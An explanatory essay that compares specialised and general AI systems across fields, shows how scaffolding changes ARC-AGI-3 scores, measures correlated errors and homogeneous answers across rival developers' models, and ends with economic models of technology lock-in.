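*DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that DeepMind used Cogentic, a system that coordinates a team of AI agents, running on an internal version of Gemini 4. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided Cogentic and also used a second mathematical agent, Aletheia 2. A week earlier, Cogentic had produced six papers with no human involvement after the first prompt, according to *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026). Measuring how much the team of agents contributed would require giving the same problems to Gemini 4 alone.

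AI systems for mathematics are still specialised, but much of the specialisation has moved from the model to the system around it. AlphaProof needed a network trained to write Lean, while Cogentic adds the parts specific to mathematics around a model from a general family. Lean now mainly checks that finished proofs are correct.

### Finance and medicine

In March 2023 the data company Bloomberg presented BloombergGPT, a large language model for finance with 50 billion parameters. About half of its training text was financial, including decades of the company's own documents. It beat open general models of similar size on financial tasks. Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared it with GPT-4, which had no special training in finance. On questions that require calculations from company reports, GPT-4 got 76% right and BloombergGPT got 43%. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking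 out the names of people and companies.

GPT-4 was newer and probably much larger, so comparing the two models is not a fair test of whether financial text helps. But that hardly mattered to a bank that wanted the best answers. Although Bloomberg's archive was valuable and private, it was mostly English text, and a larger model could learn similar skills from other text.

Smaller specialised models have done better when they start from a general one. Fin-R1, a 2025 model with 7 billion parameters, is a version of the general model Qwen that was fine-tuned and then trained with reinforcement learning on financial problems. It averaged 75 on five financial tests, while DeepSeek-R1, a general model with 671 billion parameters, averaged 78. Fin-R1 narrowly beat DeepSeek-R1 on two of the tests.

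General models have also outscored a specialized one in medicine. BioMedLM, trained from scratch on biomedical papers, scored about 50% on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam in 2022. Google's Med-PaLM 2, a general model with medical fine-tuning, reached 86.5% in May 2023. By November, Microsoft researchers had raised GPT-4's score to 90.2% without medical fine-tuning, by showing it similar solved questions and combining several of its answers.

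Comparisons of different companies' models mix the effect of medical training with differences in size and age. Daniel Jeong and colleagues avoided this in 2024 by comparing medical language models with the general models they were built from. They also chose the best prompt for each model, because a prompt that suits the medical version can make the original look worse. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical versions were clearly better in 12% of comparisons, clearly worse in 38%, and statistically tied in the rest.

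At the end of 2025, Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues gave 1,000 items on medical knowledge and clinical advice to two AI products for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, and to three general models. The general models did better, with GPT-5 in first place. Tests like this leave out things a hospital may pay for, such as links to trusted sources and to its own records.

Medical training can still make a model cheaper to run for similar accuracy. Google reported in 2025 that MedGemma, a medical model with 27 billion parameters, came within three points of DeepSeek-R1 on the licensing questions at about a tenth of the running cost. Specialised software around a general model can also reduce spending on tests. In a 2025 Microsoft study of difficult published cases, OpenAI's o3 alone diagnosed 79% correctly but ordered tests worth $7,850 per patient. With software that had o3 play a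 panel of doctors and keep track of costs, it diagnosed 80% correctly for about $2,400 per patient.

A health ministry that wants better diagnosis can adapt a current general model instead of waiting for the next one. It can spend its money on records, test cases and the surrounding software, most of which it can keep when a better model appears. Companies that sell legal software already work this way. In OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the legal AI company Harvey reports that the new model was significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at complex legal tasks. OpenAI also calls Astra its best model for programming. A product announcement is not neutral evidence, but this one shows a specialist company expecting its gains to come from a general model.

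### Proteins, weather and driving

General models have made far less progress in fields where the answer is a set of physical measurements. A specialised system in such a field can share a language model's architecture (the design of the network), its trained weights or its hardware, but only sharing the weights lets the system use what the language model has learned.

AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs presented in 2024, predicts the position of every atom in a protein and the molecules attached to it. Like a transformer, it uses attention, a calculation that relates each part of the input to the others. But its developers added parts designed for molecules, and it uses no weights from a chatbot. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs reported that its newer drug-design system, which is also specialised, was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of predicting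 how small molecules fit into unfamiliar proteins.

A general model can help a biologist use a structure-prediction system by preparing the input, running the system and explaining the result. A better general model would make this easier, but it would not make the predicted structure more accurate.

In weather forecasting, specialised AI has mainly competed with physics simulations run on supercomputers, which are also built for one field. DeepMind's GraphCast learned from about 40 years of weather records. In 2023 it beat the leading European simulation on 90% of 1,380 measures and made a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one AI chip. In December 2025, the American weather service began running a version of GraphCast that it had fine-tuned on its own data. A 16-day forecast used 0.3% of the computing power of the service's physics model. The new system was better at predicting the paths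 of tropical storms but worse at predicting their strength.

GraphCast represents the atmosphere as a network of points on the globe, so it shares less of its architecture with language models than AlphaFold does. But the general method of pretraining and fine-tuning has spread to weather forecasting too. Microsoft first trained Aurora, a foundation model for the Earth's air and water, on over a million hours of varied weather and climate data, then adapted it to air pollution, ocean waves and storm tracks.

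Self-driving systems have also started to share weights with general models. In December 2025 the robotaxi company Waymo described a system with two parts. The faster part combines data from cameras, radar and laser sensors. The slower part interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. Waymo trained this slower part with the help of Gemini, then fine-tuned it on driving data. The company then trains smaller models, which can run inside the car, to imitate the large ones.

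| System | Architecture shared with language models | Weights from a general model | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | Partly | None | AI chips |
| GraphCast | Little | None | AI chips |
| Waymo's driving system | In large part | Some, by way of Gemini | AI chips for training, a computer in the car for driving |

Progress in general models can therefore help Waymo more directly than it can help AlphaFold. But Waymo's cars also depend on sensors, maps, driving records and years of road tests that no chatbot has. Recognizing fire engines more reliably removes only one of the many reasons a car might make a mistake.

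### One model for many robot bodies

Robots have less data to learn from than chatbots do, since someone usually has to operate a robot to record each example. Data from different robots is also hard to combine, because the same command could move a one-armed robot with a two-fingered gripper quite differently from a two-armed robot on wheels.

Researchers try to pool this data through cross-embodiment training, which trains one model on data from different robot bodies. A common method is to describe movements in a shared format, such as seven numbers for the change in a gripper's position, its rotation and how far it opens. A model can then learn from several robots that a cup has a handle and that the gripper should approach it from the side. Software for each robot turns the numbers into joint movements.

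The Open X-Embodiment project tested general models for robots in 2023, using over a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. In laboratories with little data of their own, a small model trained on the pooled data succeeded 50% more often than the laboratories' previous methods. Where a robot already had plenty of data, the small model did no better than a model trained on that robot alone, but a much larger model, built from a general model of images and text, did better. The larger model was also about three times as successful as its predecessor at skills that appeared only in another robot's recordings.

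Later systems use even more outside data. The company Physical Intelligence built π0.5, a household robot model, in 2025. In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework, including other robots and web pictures and text. The finished model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not seen. A version trained without the data from other robots performed clearly worse.

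Video may add more. In February 2026, researchers at Nvidia presented DreamZero, a robot controller made from a video generator with 14 billion parameters. It predicts what the camera will see next along with the movements the robot should make. On new tasks and in new places, it did more than twice as well as leading controllers built from models of images and text. Ten to twenty minutes of video of people or other robots raised its success on unfamiliar tasks by a further 42%, even though the video contained no record of the commands behind the movements. (A rise of that size would take a success rate of 40% to about 57%.)

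These are large instances of positive transfer from general data to a physical skill. But the systems started from low success rates, and each company tests its own robots on its own tasks. A robot that can recognize a kitchen also still needs touch sensors or practice to learn how hard to squeeze a tomato.

### One model, three scores

The software around a model can matter more than the choice of model. The clearest measurements of this effect come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. A player scores well by using no more moves than a typical person.

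OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at first on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) traces much of the problem to the test's standard software, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped material with summaries, as it does in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex.

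In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further with software called Schema. It has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. They did not change the model's weights.

| Software around GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's standard setup | 13.3% |
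| OpenAI's two general settings | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.4% |

The last figure is slightly inflated because Zeng and colleagues reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. This rerun could not explain a 57-point gap.

Newer models need less of this help. GPT-6 Astra appeared less than two months after GPT-5.6. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 99.9% on a separate set of games with only OpenAI's general settings, and 62.7% on the standard setup. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 for the whole test compared with $26,000, because the model did not have to work out each game again after every move. At low reasoning effort, Astra scored 98.0% with the general settings and 17.5% without them. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, it wrote its own map readers, planners and game simulations, the kind of tools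 that people had built for earlier models.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with the adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%, respectively. The setup can also change the ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard setup with 81.2%, but its 97.7% on the adapted one (ARC Prize, *Results*) puts it behind GPT-6.2 Astra.

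The 30-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's standard and adapted scores mostly measures how much worse a model does when it loses its memory. It doesn't measure the value of engineering for ARC-AGI-3, because the adapted setup uses features that OpenAI built for all its products. ARC Prize defended the standard setup as a fair way to compare companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and now publishes both scores. Buyers will usually care more about the adapted score, because that setup is closer to the product on sale.

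Engineering for a particular test makes the most difference when developers cannot use the best model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents entered in a contest that allowed no internet access and little hardware. The agents, which used an open Qwen model, scored 75.6% on ARC-AGI-3 in nine hours on a single graphics processor. On the standard leaderboard, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another open model, scored 5.8%. The models and games differ, so this is only a rough comparison. Frieder credits many small choices rather than one component. They included removing some of the model's experts, storing its weights with less precision, and having the agents keep files of the rules they had confirmed or ruled out.

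### Where specialised systems tend to win

A specialised system has an advantage when its data differs in kind from general training data. Having private data is not enough by itself, as Bloomberg found. Laser scans of a street and measurements of air pressure at thousands of points are unlike anything on an ordinary web page, so training on the web gives a model only a small head start. The specialised system's advantage may shrink as developers add such data to general training, as they have begun to do with video for robots.

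Specialised systems also have an advantage when speed or cost is tightly limited. A car has to brake within a fraction of a second, even where it has no connection to a data centre. A weather service may want hundreds of slightly different forecasts several times a day to estimate how likely a storm is. In such cases, a small model that does one job well is more useful than a large one that responds too slowly. Lower running costs can justify a specialised version even of a language model.

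Very small models can cost very little, but they can also be much less accurate than the best general models. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It solved 44% of the puzzles in the first ARC benchmark but only 7% of those in the harder second one. The best general models solve over 98% of the first and over 95% of the second. A model as small as Vakde's might still be enough for a factory that needs to spot one kind of scratch on one kind of metal.

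A third advantage of specialized systems is that they can be trained on precise physical targets, especially when many measured answers exist. AlphaFold's developers could compare each atom's predicted position with its position in a laboratory structure, and GraphCast's could compare each predicted temperature with the one that followed. Both teams trained their networks directly to reduce these differences. A language model learns mainly to produce suitable text, and a sentence about a protein can be sensible even if it places an atom far from its true position.

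A precise target alone does not keep specialised systems ahead. Mathematics has about the most exact standard of any field, yet general models overtook them there within a year. Mathematics suits general models because proofs are text, the web and textbooks are full of them, and a mathematician can wait three hours for an answer. In a hospital, a general model is the natural choice for drafting discharge letters, but a bedside monitor still needs a specialised system to detect a dangerous heart rhythm within seconds, from electrical signals and on a small battery.

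## Are rival developers building the same thing?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot compete with one another, and each trains its own models. If those models still turn out much alike, AI is in one sense a single technology across companies. The models could be alike in the methods used to build them, the way they organise information internally, the answers they give or the mistakes they make.

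Nearly all the leading developers take a transformer through the same stages of pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but models trained in similar ways can still learn different things. Similar answers are also weak evidence that two models are alike when the questions have right answers, because good models will agree by being right. Shared mistakes are better evidence, because a question usually has many possible wrong answers.

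### Shared mistakes

Even unrelated models sometimes fail on the same question, so a count of shared mistakes should be compared with the number expected by chance. Suppose two models each get 20% of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 20% of 20%, or 4%, of questions. If they share 60% of their errors, both are wrong on 12%.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a general formula for this overlap. If the models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between their errors, then:

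Both wrong = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With two error rates of 20%, this comes to 0.04 + 0.16r.

| Correlation between errors | Both models wrong | Share of one model's errors that the other avoids |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

The last column matters to a hospital that has one model check another's work. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open models and found little benefit from choosing a checker from a different developer. They used each model's internal activity to classify claims as true or false. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims classified as true for both models fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second classification method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. About half of the overlap came from the models' individual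 error rates, which switching developers does not reduce.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of models' mistakes. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs were different.

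Random choice is too low a baseline, though, because people can make the same mistake without copying each other. For example, most people who wrongly answer the question "How many months have 28 days?" say one, when all twelve do. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) therefore compares each pair of models' shared wrong answers with how often other models chose the same wrong answer to the same question. Some pairs were more independent than others. Groups of five models chosen because their writing differed most in structure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups.

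Mistakes in the answer key could also be part of the reason better models share more errors. Suppose the key is wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions, and good models always answer those 50 correctly. Those 50 would make up a sixth of the recorded errors of a model marked wrong on 300 questions, but half of those of a model marked wrong on 100. The two best models would then seem to share many errors on questions they both answered correctly.

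### Three forecasters or one?

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) avoided the problem of answer keys by asking about events. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes had since become clear. A model's error is its estimated probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so a 70% estimate for an event that does not happen has an error of 0.7. The correlations between the three models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77.

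Some models' training data may have included the outcomes, since the questions were settled between 2019 and 2025. Spiro flagged the 27.1% of questions that all three models answered correctly with extreme confidence. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78, so this kind of leakage does not seem to explain the result. The filter would miss a question whose answer had leaked to only one of the models.

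When errors are correlated, extra opinions are worth less. If k forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of r, their average is as good as that of this many independent forecasters:

Effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Three forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different small models' errors on rough numerical estimates. At that correlation, 30 answers are equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones.

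But these figures overstate how much the models share a bias. If two forecasters say 50% for every toss of a fair coin, their errors are identical and have a correlation of 1, though neither has made a mistake. Part of Spiro's 0.77 must come from outcomes that nobody could have known. Spiro notes that human forecasters' errors usually have correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, not from people answering these 568 questions. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a clearer sign of a common bias.

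How similar two models are also depends heavily on the task. Claude's and Gemini's errors had a correlation of 0.74 in Spiro's study but only 0.12 on the 62 tasks in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026). A cluster of other models averaged 0.90 on those 62 tasks. A company that wants a second opinion from another model would do better to test pairs of models on its own work than to rely on either study's figure.

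### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

Many requests, such as those for a poem or a slogan, have no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argued that models give strikingly similar answers to these requests too. They gave 100 such requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each of the 25 they studied most closely. Another model converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 is the maximum.

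Their best-known example was a request for a metaphor about time. The answers seemed to fall into two clusters, one calling time a river and the other a weaver. Two versions of Qwen also produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues used random pairs of answers, which had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that this baseline was too weak, because most of the random pairs were answers to different requests. Any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, a language and much of their vocabulary.

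Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one calling time a river and another calling it a thief. The typical similarity of these pairs was already 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them passed 0.8, the level that was supposed to indicate convergence. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so they were still more similar than pairs with different ideas.

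The reanalysis did not reproduce the two clusters. In the original researchers' data, 90% of the answers mentioned a river, only 3% mentioned weaving, and the rest were spread across many other ideas. People have also long compared time to a river, so without people's answers to the same request, nobody can tell whether the models are unusually repetitive. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect such answers from paid volunteers, but suspected that AI had written most of them.

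### Models compared with people

Two newer studies also include answers from people. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) used 390 requests in 13 languages that volunteers had already answered, usually about three volunteers per request. The average similarity was 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people. Models' answers were more alike than people's in every language except Basque.

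All 23 models in this study were open. The smallest sometimes wrote gibberish in languages other than English, which made the models look more varied. Length could have made them look more alike, because their answers were about four times as long as people's, and two long answers may resemble each other by both covering every obvious point. Davey and colleagues checked that length did not explain the repetition within a single model, but did not check this across different models.

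*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) compared models' one-word answers by counting exact matches, so neither length nor embeddings affected the measurement. The census began in July 2026 and covered 105 models by October. Parikh asked each model eight times to name an example from each of 95 categories, such as a tree or a tool, and to "pick a word". "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, and "hammer" made up 95% for tools. When asked to pick a word, models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

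People are much less predictable. For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models' answers with the first answers American students gave in an earlier psychology study. On average, the most popular answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. When naming a tree, only 31% of the students said "oak". The exceptions included countries, where 66% of the students named the United States and the models mostly named others. The comparison is imperfect because the students answered around 2004 and were listing as many examples as they could, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one for trees.

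The criticism refutes the claim that models have only two ideas about time, and it discounts much of the similarity that came from answering the same request. There is still good evidence that different companies' models repeat one another more than people do when they answer short, open questions. The models are alike in their habits more than in their abilities, since two models can both say "oak" even if only one of them can prove a new theorem.

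### Do models organise information in the same way?

A model represents each input as a long list of neuron activity levels. Two models have different neurons, so researchers cannot compare the lists directly, but they can compare which inputs each model treats as similar. For example, if six of the ten words nearest to "violin" are the same in both models, the models share 60% of that word's neighbours.

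In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that as models improve, their representations become more alike, even if one learns from text and another from pictures. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances, which all the models would be converging towards. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but adds that researchers do not agree on what the models converge towards.

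This evidence also needed a better baseline. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 possible pairs of layers, while two 48-layer models have 2,304, so large models will seem more alike by chance. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data to measure how much similarity arises by chance. According to a summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), larger models still matched more closely on which inputs were neighbours after this correction, but the trend largely disappeared for measures that compare the whole arrangement of inputs.

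Similarly, an underground railway map and a street map agree on which stations are next to each other but not on the distances between them. Whether models also converge on the overall arrangement is unsettled, because *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that correcting for the choice of the best layers could itself have removed a real trend.

Similar representations do not guarantee similar reasoning either. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that they were most alike in how they processed the input, before they worked towards an answer. They were also most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Untrained models with random weights scored 0.864 for similarity, compared with 0.612 for trained models, so some of the similarity comes from the shared transformer design rather than from training. The untrained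 score may be inflated, though, because it comes from one of the whole-arrangement measures that Gröger and colleagues warned about.

### Why rivals' models resemble one another

The most obvious cause is that every large developer trains on much of the same public web, with its facts, clichés and errors. Spiro found that before ChatGPT appeared, forecasters on Metaculus were overoptimistic about much the same subjects as the models, which suggests that the models learned this bias from human writing. But the comparison covered only five subjects.

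Parikh's census suggests that models' favourite answers begin to emerge before fine-tuning. For each category, Parikh took about six popular answers and checked which one several open base models assigned the highest probability. In 56% to 68% of categories, it was the answer that most other models give, compared with 17% by chance. Fine-tuning on example conversations then made the models give that answer much more often. Word frequency cannot fully explain this, because the winning answer was the most common of the candidates in ordinary text in only 14 of 96 categories.

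Developers can also train models on rivals' outputs, either deliberately, by collecting a stronger model's answers as examples, or by accident, because the web now contains so much AI-written text. Two models trained on the same third model's outputs could share mistakes that neither would have learned from human writing. Jiang and colleagues suggest this as one possible cause of similar answers, but companies reveal too little about their training data for outsiders to check. Kim and colleagues found one suspicious pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, that chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no public connection between the two models.

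Published methods also spread quickly. Google published the transformer in 2017, and DeepMind later published its Chinchilla advice on model size, so any rival could use them. Employees who change companies bring unpublished knowledge with them, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Most developers also use Nvidia's chips or others that are good at the same kind of calculation, so designs that need a different kind are slow and expensive to test. These three causes mainly explain why the methods are alike, and do much less to explain similarities in the models' writing, such as why so many of them use the word "serendipity" so often.

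None of these causes forces models to be the same. DeepSeek made two of the 105 models in the census from the same pretrained base, but one was among the least conventional and the other was close to average. The difference came from later training, so a developer that wanted a more distinctive model could probably make one without pretraining a new base.

### Where developers differ

Some researchers are pursuing other designs. Diffusion language models draft a whole passage and refine it in several rounds, whereas chatbots normally write one word at a time. State-space models compress the preceding text into a memory of fixed size, so long texts take less computation to process. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, left Meta to work on "world models", which learn to predict what will happen in an environment rather than which word comes next. If one of these designs overtook the transformer,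 today's similarity in methods would prove temporary, though rivals would probably copy the new design quickly.

Companies also disagree about whether to publish a model's weights or keep the model closed, so that people can use it only by sending requests to its owner. The choice can also affect how a model is trained, as it did when Moonshot left hacking material out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

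Open and closed models may also end up doing different jobs. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that companies will increasingly use open models for repetitive work, such as processing business records. It expects closed models to keep an advantage in some harder tasks, partly because their owners can learn from what users do.

Developers also choose between cheap models and strong ones. Amazon released the open-weight model Ergo in December 2026. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo completed 65% of tasks at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which completed 85%, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

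How much a customer gains from using both models depends on how often they fail on the same tasks. Suppose Opus completes 85% of tasks at $1 each, Ergo completes 65% at 10 cents each, and the customer can tell when Ergo has failed. The customer could try Ergo first and pass the 35% it fails to Opus, for an average cost of 10 + 35 = 45 cents per task. If the models fail independently, together they complete 65% + 35% × 85%, or about 95% of tasks. If Opus fails only where Ergo also fails, they complete 85%, the same as Opus alone, for less than half the price.

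### How many companies are near the frontier?

In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, Barnett predicted that only a few companies could supply the best foundation models, because training one costs so much before it earns anything. Korinek and Vipra (2024) also attributed the market's concentration to this upfront cost, along with the costs of skilled staff and large datasets. They cited estimates that the cost of training the most advanced models had grown about threefold a year for 15 years, and that Google's first Gemini had cost $630 million.

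The forecast has held up well for the most capable models. The newsletter Interconnects counted four substantial providers of closed models, while open-weight developers were far more numerous. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 the four highest-scoring models on one widely used index were closed and the next four were open. However, no company has kept a large lead. GPT-4 was well ahead in 2023, but by late 2024 several companies were competing closely.

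Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. For each open-weight model, he found the first closed model on the market to reach the same score on an index designed for comparisons over time.

| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
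| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model and matched the best closed model of 93 days earlier. Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. These figures probably understate the gap, because companies may have had stronger models that they had not released. The gap also depends on the test used. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because some developers train on material that resembles the public questions. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at about four months.

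Barnett also expected a company that used a hundredth of the leader's training computation to have almost no customers. If spending on training grows about 3.1-fold a year and better algorithms add the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, effective training computation grows about 19-fold a year. At that rate, a 93-day lag amounts to a factor of about two, and a company would have to be 19 months behind to reach a factor of 100. Both growth rates are uncertain, but it is unsurprising that people still use open-weight models that are a few months behind.

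Barnett's argument about fixed costs also applies differently once a company publishes its weights. Only the original developer has to pay for pretraining, so a small company can build a competitive product by adapting Kimi or Qwen. A few companies can therefore make foundation models while many sell AI products. Those products would still share the flaws of the few models they were built on.

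## Would different paths and outcomes appear without central coordination?

No government or treaty body decides which kinds of AI the world's companies develop, so one might expect variety. The argument is that AI is modular, so no single advance decides everything, and that developers will therefore take different paths, leading to different outcomes for different societies.

AI is largely modular in weather forecasting, but much less so in programming, law and translation, where applications rely on the same few foundation models.

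Even a completely modular technology can become uniform through competition. Separate firms can improve locomotives, wagons and signals, and an engineer can lay the rails at almost any distance apart. Yet more than half of the world's railway routes use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches. In *Path Dependence*, Puffert traces this gauge to the coal tramways near Newcastle where George Stephenson worked before he built some of the first modern railways. Builders of later lines copied it so that trains could run on neighbouring track, although most engineers would have preferred a wider gauge.

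Different paths can also lead to the same outcome. If ten companies build unrelated translation programs, translators may lose work no matter which program customers buy. Outcomes could also differ between societies even if every developer built the same thing, because one technology can affect people in very different ways.

### Three tools for one job

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) describes three hypothetical AI tools for aircraft mechanics. The Automator uses video from a hard-hat camera to instruct an untrained worker. The Assistant helps a trained mechanic diagnose rare faults and fills in the paperwork. Liftoff uses simulated repairs to teach aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft.

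All three could run on the same foundation model. But airlines using the Automator would no longer need to pay for a mechanic's training, so wages would fall. The Assistant would let trained mechanics do harder work. Liftoff would prepare them for a growing industry where few people have the skills yet, so it would displace hardly anyone.

The three economists call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills more valuable. Gans, in *WTF is pro-worker AI*, complains that after reading their paper he still does not know what the term means. The Assistant illustrates the difficulty, because it could also let beginners compete with experienced mechanics for the harder jobs. Acemoglu and his co-authors accept this, and count only tools that create new kinds of work as clearly good for workers. Mechanics' pay would depend heavily on which tools airlines bought, whatever the tools were called.

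### How chance can make everyone choose the same thing

The economist Brian Arthur studied what happens when two new technologies compete and each becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Adoption can add value because engineers learn from experience, or because users benefit from having the same equipment as everyone else. Arthur found in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) that one technology eventually takes the whole market, even if neither is better.

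In Puffert's numerical version, half of the adopters value technology A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half do the reverse. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for everyone. The table shows what the half who initially prefer B do as the number of earlier adopters grows.

| Earlier adopters of A | Earlier adopters of B | Value of A to B's supporters | Value of B to B's supporters | Their choice |
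|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 10 | B |
| 40 | 30 | 12 | 13 | B |
| 60 | 40 | 14 | 14 | Either |
| 80 | 55 | 16 | 15.5 | A |

If a people have adopted A and b have adopted B, B's supporters switch to A when:

8 + 0.1a > 10 + 0.1b, or a − b > 20

A's supporters already prefer A, so once A leads by more than 20 adopters, everyone chooses it and the lead can only grow, which is called lock-in.

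Before that point, the result depends on who happens to arrive next. If the two kinds of adopter are equally likely, A's lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one each time. One side will eventually get 21 ahead, after an average of 21², or 441, adopters. In this model, the absence of a planner leads to uniformity, and chance decides which technology wins. If an early accident puts A ten adopters ahead, its chance of winning is 31/42, or about 74%, even though it is no better than B.

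Lock-in requires a lead greater than the difference in preference divided by the benefit from each adopter, here 2/0.1 = 20. If each adopter added only 0.01, the lead would have to exceed 200, which would take around 40,000 adopters on average. A market can therefore stay mixed for a very long time when popularity adds little benefit.

Some technologies become less attractive as they spread. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive once engineers have used the best sites for dams, so buyers turn to other sources and the market stays mixed. Something similar could happen in AI if high demand raised the price of one company's chips and made other chips worth trying. Technologies can also share a market if they suit different conditions. Arthur's example is cotton spinning, where two kinds of machine coexisted into the 1920s because the less efficient one could handle a wider range of cotton.

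### Can companies escape lock-in?

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that foresight and ownership can prevent a bad technology from winning. Puffert discusses a second example of Arthur's in which everyone has the same preferences. Technology A is worth 10 at first and gains 0.1 with each adopter, while technology B starts at 4 but gains 0.3. People who think only of themselves all choose A, which is worth 20 after 100 adopters, whereas B would have been worth 34.

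If a company owned B and knew these numbers, it could pay people to adopt B. The first adopter would need a payment of 6, the next 5.7, and so on until B caught up with A after 20 adopters. The payments would total 63, which the company could recover by charging later customers more. But someone has to foresee that B will improve faster, and people often cannot foresee this with new technologies.

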